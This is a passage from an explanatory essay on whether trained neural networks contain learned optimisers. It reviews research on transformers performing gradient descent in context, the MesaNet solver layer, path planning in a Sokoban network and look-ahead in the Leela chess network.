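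A network could also calculate the best fit with a formula. The least-squares weight is Σ x<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub> ÷ Σ x<sub>i</sub>², which is 10 ÷ 5 = 2 in the example. A single gradient step would give the same weight if the learning rate were 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. So we can't tell from a perfect prediction whether the network used many steps, one well-chosen step or the formula.

### The evidence from 2023

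The best-known experiments on this question are by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest kind, each item was a list of numbers, and the next item was that list multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus random noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, so the network had to estimate it from the items already seen instead of memorising one, much as w is estimated from the examples above.

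The results were clearest for a single layer of linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues worked out by hand which weights would make such a layer perform one step of gradient descent on the squared error. They then trained a layer in the ordinary way, and it ended up with nearly the same weights and the same accuracy. When they fitted the learning rate and the starting point of the step, the formula reproduced the layer's outputs perfectly. This is strong evidence about what the layer computes, because it comes from the weights as well as the behaviour. But it covers only one step, which can also be described as a lookup, at least when the step starts from zero.

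One method that von Oswald and colleagues constructed for deeper networks uses most of the layers to prepare the query and then takes a single gradient step. In the line-fitting example, the preparation would turn the query 3 into 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, and multiplying by Σ x<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub> = 10 would then give 6. Linear attention can multiply but not divide, so the layers have to approach 0.6 through repeated corrections. When each input is a long list of numbers, the division becomes a set of linear equations, and each layer makes the solution a little more accurate.

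A trained network with six layers of linear attention performed almost as well as six steps of this method. The researchers had tuned the method for accuracy, not to imitate the network, which makes the match more convincing. They could also replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head (a unit of an attention layer) with an expression that had only 16, with almost no loss in performance. However, they found it hard to interpret that expression as the method they had constructed.

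They therefore turned to probes, which recovered both the next item and the prepared query more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones. The result for the next item is weak evidence, since predictions should improve with depth in almost any network that works. The result for the prepared query is more specific, because it is an unusual quantity that many other methods would not need, though this evidence comes only from a probe.

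Standard transformers, with softmax and MLP layers, gave similar results. Their first attention layer joined each item to the one before it, which creates the pairs of inputs and answers that a fitting procedure needs. When the items contained enough numbers, replacing any one of the later softmax layers with linear attention barely affected the predictions. This is evidence against induction heads, circuits that look for similar items earlier in the sequence and copy what followed them, as a full explanation of these networks. If they were the full explanation, the softmax would be needed to pick out the closest matches. Accuracy should also get much worse as the items get longer, which does not happen with least squares.

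The theory also explained why the trained networks' error briefly rose before it fell when the researchers gave them ordinary regression examples in the order x<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, y<sub>2</sub>. The first layer joins every neighbouring pair, so it also treats x<sub>2</sub> as the answer to y<sub>1</sub>. A least-squares program given the same false pairs showed the same rise in error.

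The deeper networks seem to have learned an iterative way to solve linear equations. The disagreement between Wentworth and Vendrov over Gauss-Jordan elimination also bears on whether this makes them optimisers. The case for calling them optimisers is somewhat stronger than it is for elimination, because the networks improve an approximate solution in stages, whereas elimination has no solution until the end. Von Oswald and colleagues called the procedure a mesa-optimiser, but said more work was needed outside their controlled setting.

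### When training leads to gradient descent

These experiments left open whether training reliably produces gradient descent or just happened to do so for these sequences. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, answered this for one layer of linear attention. Their sequences also follow a hidden matrix, but they have no noise, and the matrix is a simpler kind that multiplies each number in the list separately. They proved that, under a condition on how the sequences begin, training produces a layer that performs one step of gradient descent from zero on the squared error.

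The condition is that certain averages of products of the numbers in the first item are zero. It holds, for example, if the numbers are independent and come from the same bell curve centred on zero. The proof also assumes that the layer's initial weights have a simple diagonal form, though simulations with random initial weights gave similar results.

The layer learned gradient descent but still did its task poorly. When the first items came from a bell curve, its predictions were on average only a fifth of the correct size, however long the sequence. The line-fitting example suggests why. One step gives the right answer only if the learning rate suits the inputs, and the rate of 0.2 was right there because the squares of 1 and 2 add up to 5. Sequences with larger numbers need a smaller rate, but the layer must use one rate for all sequences. Large numbers also cause the largest errors, so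 training settles on a rate that is too small for most sequences. Zheng and colleagues found that the layer succeeds if every first item has only one non-zero number, always of the same size, because one rate then suits every sequence.

Without the condition, training generally does not produce plain gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues proved this for sequences that all start with a list of ones. In simulations, the layer seemed instead to learn preconditioned gradient descent, which takes steps of different sizes in different directions. This agrees with a result by Ahn and colleagues on prompts made of regression examples. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their result as showing that the best possible linear transformer performs a single preconditioned step. So even when the condition does not hold, the layer may still be doing something closely related to plain gradient descent.

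Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which these proofs don't cover. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) partly addresses this by showing that, for in-context regression, softmax attention behaves like linear attention when the prompt is very long.

Two papers point to a different method, at least for fitting a straight line with a slope and an intercept. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a small transformer that calculates the least-squares answer from its formula, using layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations, to do the division. The paper describes the evidence that training produces gradient descent as still unclear. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that gradient descent needs four steps to match the formula, and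 that the small transformer seems too simple to carry out four steps. If so, a trained transformer of this size that matches the formula's accuracy probably computes the answer directly. That argument would fail if someone found a way to fit four steps into a transformer this small.

### Disputes about pretrained language models

All of these results come from networks trained on artificial number problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that such results are little evidence about language models trained on ordinary text. They distinguished the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a given task from the claim that in-context learning in any pretrained model is gradient descent. Researchers had often treated evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second.

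One of their arguments is that, in a model the size of LLaMa-7B, the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, whereas LLaMa-7B's actual matrices are much denser. This objection is weak, because a network can do the same calculation with its features mixed across many neurons, and the matrices would then have few zeros. A better objection is that the construction sets its step size according to the number of examples, and there is no account of how a language model would learn to do that.

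Shen and colleagues also gave LLaMa-7B eight examples of a news-classification task in ten different orders. Its predictions depended on the order, in a way that gradient descent on the same examples did not match. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, and the result rules out an exact equivalence with it. The result is weaker evidence against an approximate version inside the model, because each word in a prompt can use only the words before it, and a fitting procedure built under that restriction might depend on the order too. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

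*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) checked the measurements earlier researchers had used to show a similarity between in-context learning and gradient descent in language models. Untrained transformers scored as well as pretrained ones. An untrained network has not learned a fitting procedure, so high scores cannot be evidence of one. The paper also notes that gradient descent updates a layer using the error in the final output, so the update depends on later layers, whereas in a forward pass a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. A version of gradient descent restricted in the same way as the forward pass resembled in-context learning more closely.

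More recently, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looked for specific algorithms inside 12 pretrained language models by comparing their predictions with those of several known algorithms. The tests used sequences of up to about 4,000 symbols from 75 hidden Markov models, which are systems that move at random between hidden states, each of which produces some symbols more often than others. The task is like that of an observer who can see whether people carry umbrellas but can't see the weather.

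No algorithm matched the models in every case. Dai and colleagues confidently ruled out only one, the Baum-Welch algorithm, which repeatedly revises its estimate of the hidden system to fit the symbols better. Baum-Welch did well on short sequences, where the language models were still improving gradually.

They then used probes and activation patching on Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model. The candidates included a predictor that used only the latest symbol and one that combined the last few. When the latest symbol almost revealed the hidden state, patching in either predictor's output from another sequence changed the model's answer to match. When the model had to combine many unreliable symbols, patching in the output of the predictor that used only the latest symbol had almost no effect, though a probe could still read that output easily. Patching in the other predictor's output changed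 the answer in both cases, and had the strongest effect of the candidates.

Dai and colleagues concluded that language models "do not implement statistically optimal, iterative inference" but seem to learn approximations that resemble gradient descent and use a limited number of recent symbols. The evidence is better for the limited number of symbols than for gradient descent. Their patches changed the predictor's output but not the process that would have set its weights, and a model might set those weights just by counting which symbols tend to follow which. The experiments also covered only artificial sequences.

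Gaussian processes offer another possible account. They calculate a prediction from the similarities between inputs and don't need gradient steps. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well Gaussian processes reproduce language models' predictions of numerical functions, though a close match would not show how the models compute those predictions internally.

### A solver built into the layer

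Engineers can also build an optimiser into a layer deliberately. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues proposed a layer that finds the least-squares fit at every word, instead of taking one gradient step towards it. The original version was slow to train and became unstable when it had to discard old information. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald and colleagues describe a version without these problems and train it in language models with up to a billion parameters.

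Like linear attention, the layer treats keys as inputs and values as answers. Its output for a query q is:

G(H + Λ)<sup>−1</sup>q

G is the sum of the products of values and keys, H is the sum of the products of keys with themselves, and Λ is a penalty that keeps the fitted weights small. In the line-fitting example, G is 10 and H is 5, so without a penalty the layer returns 10 ÷ 5 × 3 = 6. Linear attention doesn't use H, and with a learning rate of 0.1 it returns 0.1 × 10 × 3 = 3. The actual layer also gives less weight to older words.

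In a language model H is a large matrix, so the layer has to solve a set of linear equations for every query. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which starts with a rough solution and improves it step by step. With no steps, the layer is the same as linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues normally ran 30 steps. Letting each attention head stop once its solution was accurate enough reduced the average to about nine steps with no loss of performance. Running too few steps everywhere made predictions worse, especially late in a text. In each layer, one or two heads needed more steps as the text grew longer, while others needed few throughout.

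The largest model predicted text about as well on average as a standard transformer of the same size, and better than the other recurrent models in the comparison. It was much worse than the transformer at finding specific information in its input, scoring 41.8% on tests of this ability against the transformer's 52.3%. A layer whose solver takes 30 steps also does roughly 30 times as much arithmetic as linear attention.

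MesaNet is a clearer case of an optimiser inside a network than any of the rewritings. Its design includes both an objective and a solver, which improves its solution step by step and stops when the solution is good enough. Training sets the weights that produce the keys and values, and these determine which fitting problem each head solves. Von Oswald and colleagues likewise say that training discovers the objectives but not the optimisers.

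Even this network does not consist entirely of optimisers. Its solvers alternate with ordinary MLP layers, and nothing in the design makes those layers search. The components that compute the keys, values and queries finish before the solver starts, like the circuit that reads the total in the coin puzzle. Under the strictest criterion, they therefore provide the optimiser's inputs but are not part of it. The solvers' objectives would also be of little use for retargeting an AI system, because they concern matching values to keys in the recent text rather than achieving anything in the world.

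## A Sokoban network that plans

Engineers built optimisers into MesaNet. A small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban had no built-in planner, but during training it learned a procedure that builds paths, prunes them and selects among them. Researchers have traced much of this procedure through the weights, so we can examine whether each part of the network contributes to the planning.

### The game and the network

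In Sokoban, a player on a grid of walls and floor has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level impossible. The training levels had four boxes on a 10×10 board with walls around the edge.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, in 2019. The network has three layers and runs them three times for every move. It keeps its internal state from one move to the next, so it can continue a calculation across moves. Each layer stores this state in 32 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board.

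The channels influence one another through kernels, which are 3×3 grids of weights. A kernel computes a new number for a square from the old numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, and the network applies the same kernel everywhere on the board. Information can therefore move only one square at a time, except through a shortcut that pools it over the whole board.

The network learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase a reward. It gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, and it lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. Nobody gave it a simulator of the game or a planning algorithm. The research organisation FAR.AI used 2 billion moves to train the version that most of this section describes.

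### Extra time and pacing

The first evidence of planning came from the network's behaviour. Guez and colleagues found that it solved more levels when it saw the opening position several times before moving. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found that six of these "thinking steps" raised the solve rate by 4.7 percentage points. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rate rose from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. A non-recurrent network with more than twice as many parameters solved only 59.4% of the medium levels.

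The extra time seems to help by preventing hasty pushes. On levels that the network could solve only with thinking steps, it put the first box on a target about four moves too early when it didn't have those steps.

The network also gains thinking time on its own. At the start of some levels, the player walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each move carries a 0.1-point penalty. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) reported that six thinking steps removed about 75% of the cycles that began in the first five moves, and that 82% of cycles disappeared when the network received as many thinking steps as the cycle would have taken. When they retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still, it stood still more often, but the total time it spent on cycles and standing still hardly changed. Most of the pacing therefore seems to be a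 way to get more computation rather than a mistake.

A benefit from extra thinking time is still only weak evidence of search. The number of thinking steps a level needed was unrelated to the number of positions the A* algorithm had to examine, so the network probably wasn't running a standard search like A*. But it seems to spread one calculation over several moves. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) found that the plans in a two-layer Sokoban network started out less complete than those in a four-layer one but caught up within a few moves.

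### Plans that a probe can read

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same design that they had trained. Under their definition, a network plans if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions.

They used linear probes that read only the 32 numbers a layer stores for one square. One probe predicted which way the player would next push a box off that square, and another predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had computed something that a simple probe could not compute from the board alone. Across the whole board, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from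 the targets, often several at once. In some levels a direct but impossible route appeared first, then a longer one replaced it.

To test whether these plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the network's state to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the long one. After these edits, the player walked the long route in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%, depending on the layer edited. Random edits of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of cases.

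This is good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker. It consists mostly of examples in which a better plan replaced a worse one, and a set of rules for repairing bad plans could produce the same examples.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) later gave teams of AI agents the same research question and a trained network, but not the results. The teams recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They did best on findings from probes and did not discover that the plans grow from both ends.

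In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also found plans that influenced the network's actions, but they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They could not find a representation of each plan's value, or several plans present at the same time.

### How the network builds a path

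The 2025 analysis largely reversed that conclusion by examining the channels and the weights between them. Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which store future moves. A strong activation at a square in a "box down" channel means that if a box reaches that square, the player will push it down. A route is represented as a chain of neighbouring squares, each active in the channel for the direction of the move from that square.

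Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then moves into a short-term channel.

The first kernels detect the boxes, the player and the targets, and activate short stretches of path leading away from each box and back from each target. Extension kernels then lengthen these stretches. Some copy an activation to the next square in the same direction, and others copy it into the channel for a different direction, which makes the path turn. The kernels that continue a path straight ahead have larger weights, so a path usually turns only when it can't go straight. Walls and targets contribute negative values that stop the path from growing past them.

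The same kernels remove bad paths. When a path hits a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the path and weakens it square by square. Taufeeque and colleagues traced this on a 20×20 level. A path growing backward from the target reached a junction, continued up, turned at one wall and ran into another. The negative value spread back to the junction, where the path switched to the other direction and eventually joined the path from the box. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the network's plan went through the wall.

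They repeated this intervention on 512 levels, choosing squares where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in long-term channels but only 49% in short-term ones. The researchers attribute the difference to negative values having other uses in short-term channels, such as choosing between directions. That is plausible, but they did not test it by excluding those cases.

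Finally, the network turns its paths into moves. To push a box down, the player must stand above it, so one kernel copies the box's path, shifted up by one square, into a player channel. Other channels then pick out the next move and pass it to the output layers.

### A level with two equal routes

In one test level, a box can reach its target by two equally long routes, either down and then right or right and then down. During the first move, both routes start to appear, and the activations for "down" and "right" on the box's square are about the same. The extension kernels then lengthen both routes from both ends.

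A winner-takes-all mechanism breaks the tie during the second move. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at every square, while each channel reinforces itself. Suppose "down" has a value of 0.55 and "right" has 0.50, and each update adds half of a direction's own value and subtracts half of the other's. The gap doubles with each update, so the values are 0.575 and 0.475 after one update and 0.925 and 0.125 after four. In the real network, "down" reinforces itself slightly more strongly than "right", so the box goes down first.

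When the researchers deleted the kernels that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active. This result is better evidence of selection than anything in the 2024 paper, because it shows two candidates present at once and identifies the weights used to select between them.

### Testing the explanation

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what different groups of channels had built up over earlier moves. They replaced each group's state with the one the network would have computed from the previous position alone, starting from a blank state.

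| Channels erased | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The random selection matters because erasing 59 channels could do more damage than erasing 37 by removing more information. When equal numbers were erased, erasing path channels still did about four times as much damage. However, the test measures only the effect of losing information stored in the channels. If a channel recomputes its contents at every move, erasing it could do little damage even if the channel is essential.

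The second test shows that some of the other 37 channels are essential. The researchers edited channels according to their labels and measured how often they could make the player take a different move in 10,000 positions from ordinary levels.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player paths | 88.1% |
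| Box paths only | 86.3% |
| Player paths only | 53.2% |
| Box directions, using the 2024 probes | 82.5% |
| Player directions, using the 2024 probes | 20.7% |

Editing the channels that hold the next move, which are not path channels, almost always changed what the player did. The player paths scored lower, partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included pushes. Editing the labelled channels worked better than using probes, especially for the player's own moves. Bush and colleagues' success rates are not directly comparable, because they counted an edit as successful only if the player solved a handmade level by the intended long route.

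A third test used the explanation to repair a failure. The network's output layers fit only 10×10 boards, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that reads the next move on a board of any size. The network then solved the 20×20 level with the dead end but failed on 30×30 and 40×40 versions. The paths faded as they grew, apparently because training had made the kernels only strong enough for small boards. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the network's state by 1.2 extended the paths, and the network solved the 40×40 version. Multiplying all the network's weights worked less well. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 board got stuck in a loop and other activations became chaotic.

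The repair is strong evidence for the explanation of path extension, since a wrong explanation would be unlikely to lead to the right weights to strengthen. The repair has limits, as paths still fade on much larger boards.

The mechanism also isn't specific to one training run. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically. All four had short- and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed a clear winner-takes-all pattern. In the main network, that pattern appeared after about 19 million moves, less than 1% of its training. But all five networks share one design, and a transformer trained on Sokoban might learn a quite different mechanism.

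### Which parts belong to the search

The channel table is a good test of the universal claim, which should be easiest to support in a network that plans. The last column applies the strictest criterion, that a part must perform an identifiable step of the search. Its judgements are inferences from the mechanism, not the researchers' own classification.

| Channel group | Number | Contents | Part of the search? |
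|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes from each square | Yes, they hold the candidates and their strengths |
| Player movement | 10 | Future steps from each square | Yes, where they find a path to a box |
| Combined path | 29 | Mixtures of several directions | Probably |
| Next move at the player's square | 4 | The move about to happen | Mostly no, they read the result |
| Next move over the whole board | 4 | The same move, copied to every square | No |
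| Locations | 8 | Mainly targets, with some boxes and the player | No, they supply information to the search |
| No label | 21 | Unknown | Unknown |

Even in this network, not every circuit is an optimiser or part of one. The clearest counterexample is the four channels that copy the next move across the board, because they act only after the network has chosen the move and just make it easier for the output layers to read. The location channels are harder to classify. They resemble the circuit that reads the total in the coin puzzle, but their signals also help to stop paths at targets. The weights that stop the paths are part of the search, but the channels themselves hold facts that don't depend on which paths the network considers.

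Not every part of the search is an optimiser. An extension kernel on its own only shifts activity from one square to the next. Like the adder in the coin puzzle, it has no alternatives to compare, and it would extend a useless path as readily as a good one. Many individual kernels don't show the extension pattern clearly, and it emerges only when the researchers average them. The channels and kernels carry out the search together over several steps.

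The count is incomplete because 21 channels are unlabelled. Taufeeque and colleagues think some of them hold heuristics that matter on harder levels, although they describe the group in an appendix as "not very useful". A heuristic that strengthened promising paths would be part of the search, but one that blocked an obviously bad push at the last moment might not be.

The boundary between labelled and unlabelled channels is also less sharp than it looks in the table. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activity from the board and the future moves. The average correlation was 0.66 for box-movement channels but only 0.48 for combined path channels, not much higher than the 0.40 for unlabelled ones. They consider these figures lower bounds, because their linear method can't capture rejected plans or changes in a plan's strength. Still, nearly half of the 59 path channels are in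 the combined group, so the label "path channel" is more certain for some than for others.

### Whether the network is a mesa-optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as proof that an agentic mesa-optimiser exists. They contrast it with transformers that fit a regression model to their input, which they call "hardly agentic behavior". The Sokoban network does pursue something in an environment, and the two-route level shows that it compares candidates. The harder part of the definition is that an optimiser must represent its objective explicitly and use it to rank candidates.

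The researchers argue that activation in the path channels works like a value function, the part of a planning program that estimates how good an option is. Activation stays strong along paths that reach a target and weakens along blocked ones, and the network selects the strongest path. But no single number represents the value of a whole plan. Each square has its own activation, each layer has its own version of the plan, and the network treats each box separately.

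This value does not include path length. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this with a level that had routes of 7 and 13 squares. They started the network with both routes already drawn to within two squares of the target. Both routes connected, but the longer one had a stronger activation when it did, and the network chose it. When they instead started the longer route three squares from the target and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one.

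The network normally takes short routes because paths grow one square at a time, so short ones tend to connect first. Once a path connects, the winner-takes-all mechanism suppresses the others. The researchers treat this as a harmless difference between the network's objective and its training reward, which subtracts 0.1 points per move. On a stricter reading, the network has no objective for path length, only a process that usually favours short paths.

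A coin circuit could work in the same way. Suppose it builds all possible payments in parallel, adding one coin to each at a time, and returns the first to reach 6. It returns 3+3, because that payment is complete after two coins and all the others need more. The circuit finds the payment with the fewest coins without counting them. This is breadth-first search, so the Sokoban network could still be searching even though it has no length score. But without one, the only criterion it has been shown to use is crude: a path should connect a box to a target soon.

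The claim is also incomplete for the puzzle as a whole. Solving Sokoban requires pushing boxes in a workable order, and the researchers can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes changes the plan in ways that don't match the best solution.

The researchers' wording has varied. The title of the 2025 version mentioned a value function, but in their conference slides they call it "sort of a value function". The title of the conference paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), refers to planning but not to search or a value function. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The network is a learned planner that selects among candidate paths, so it meets definitions of an optimiser based on selection. It meets Hubinger and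 colleagues' definition only if a pattern of activations that favours connected paths counts as an explicit objective.

An earlier project that led to the Sokoban work used an even looser standard for what counts as an optimizer. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that fills in a maze's dead ends until only the route remains. The essay calls this "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but the mazes had only one route between any two points, so the network had no alternative complete routes to rank. This is closer to Wentworth's broad definition of search, though the essay notes that the network's range of goals is very limited.

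Editing the channels that mark targets might make the Sokoban network send boxes somewhere else. Making it prefer long routes would be much harder, because it has no path-length score to reverse, and slowing the growth of short paths would mean changing the kernels that build every path.

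## Look-ahead in a chess network and what overrides it

The Sokoban network can spread its planning over many repeated steps, but the transformer in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero has to assess a position in one forward pass. The engine normally combines this network with a tree search, which tries out moves and replies. Researchers who studied the network without the search found that it still uses future moves to choose the present one. In thousands of positions, though, it ranks the winning move first partway through its layers and then plays a different move.

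### The network without its tree search

The network has 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. It processes each of the board's 64 squares as a language model processes a word, so every square has its own activations, and attention can move information between any two squares. The network scores a move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. A bot that ran a slightly smaller version once per move reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

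The network learned by imitating the results of tree searches guided by an earlier version of itself. In Millidge's terms it is an amortised optimiser, because it learned to go straight from a position to the move a search would have found. It could do this by storing a huge number of patterns, by working out future moves inside the forward pass, or both.

### Three findings from 2024

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for representations of future moves inside the chess network Leela. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not. This filter was meant to remove puzzles that simple heuristics can solve. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate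 by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook move before it plays the knight move, perhaps in its activations for h4.

The first test used activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network's output. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged only 0.55.

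They next found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. This path depends on a single attention weight out of about 1.5 million. Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. When the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. In the example, this would prevent the network from using the fact that a rook on h4 attacks the king. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

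Finally, a probe given the first move's landing square could predict the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The interventions show that the network also uses information stored on the third move's landing square.

The layer-12 head seems fairly specialised. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. In the remaining puzzles, removing the single weight had less effect than removing the head's other weights.

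### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The effects weakened with distance, and the seventh move seemed close to the network's limit. The layer-12 head responded to similar patterns of captures whether they occurred in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, which suggests a reusable mechanism. The head mattered more in positions that led to checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in other positions.

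Representing one good continuation is look-ahead, but a search has to compare candidates. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. The network might recognise a familiar sacrifice together with its follow-up, and play the sacrifice without representing any alternative.

To test whether the network represented alternative lines of play, Cruz looked for puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each move had a clear reply and follow-up. Only about 600 of 4 million Lichess puzzles met all his conditions. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. The layer-12 head appeared to carry information back along each line separately.

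This is evidence that more than one continuation affects the choice, though the comparison may be very simple. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that lowers the score of one move raises the probability of the others. The network could score each first move by its own follow-up and compare the scores only at the output, which would arguably be a small search with two candidates. But a network that had separately recognised two familiar patterns would give the same result, and Cruz acknowledges that he can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

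Another reason for caution is that patching the landing squares of the opponent's best replies had little direct effect in either set of experiments, except where the player's own moves landed on the same squares. A chess search normally depends on finding those replies. The effect may be small because the replies in these puzzles are mostly obvious.

One critic argued that all the 2024 findings fit a network that has learned patterns spanning several moves. He tested Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games, and it chose the right first move in slightly more than half. Leela also estimates its chance of winning, which should be near 100% if it has seen a forced checkmate. Its estimate averaged about 40% for the checkmates it solved and 30% for those it missed. One of the researchers behind the 2024 findings replied that the problems were probably so hard that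 many correct first moves were partly luck. He also thought look-ahead might well account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

### Puzzles solved in the middle and lost at the end

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) asked whether look-ahead decides which moves the network plays. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a given point and passed the result to the part of the network that scores moves, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. The choices improve with depth, from a rating of 993 after layer 5 to 1,670 after the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network.

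In many puzzles, however, the winning move ranked first after an earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In one of them, Black can sacrifice the queen on b1 and then give checkmate with a rook. The sacrifice had a probability of 57% after the second-to-last layer but 36.0% in the final output, just behind a quiet pawn move with 36.1%. Yet when the researchers gave the network the position after each move, it estimated Black's chance of winning at 99.3% after the sacrifice and 0.2% after the pawn move.

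The same puzzle shows why ranking a move first in an early layer isn't proof of look-ahead. The queen sacrifice is also a capture, and it already had a probability of 63% after the first layer. Early layers tend to favour captures, whether good or bad.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore selected positions that were likely to need look-ahead. They used filters like those from 2024, requiring a smaller network to give the winning first move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply one above 70%. The winning move had to rank first after some earlier layer but not in the output. The full network also had to give each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the preceding moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed similar filters. The condition on later moves ensures that the network can finish the winning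 line, but not that it computed the whole line from the start.

The look-ahead tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching the third move's landing square had a clear effect in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for that test. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

Look-ahead was usually present, but the winning move might still have ranked first for another reason. The researchers tested this on 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move ranked first after the second-to-last layer. When they removed the single weight in the layer-12 head, the move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the head's other weights. Removing the corresponding weight in a second head as well raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. Information can take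 other paths, so 29.9% and 44.4% are lower bounds on how often the ranking depended on look-ahead. Still, heuristics could have produced many of the intermediate solutions.

### The last layer and safe play

In most of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move loses first place in the last MLP layer. It ranked first in 43.7% of these puzzles after the second-to-last layer and in 63.4% after the attention part of the last layer. The figure was zero after the final MLP because the researchers had selected puzzles that the network got wrong. An MLP can't collect information from other squares, so it can only change how the network uses the information already at each square.

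The last layer improves the network's play in general, even though it does harm in these particular positions. If the network had stopped one layer earlier, it would have chosen the right first move in only 76.7% of the puzzles it normally solves.

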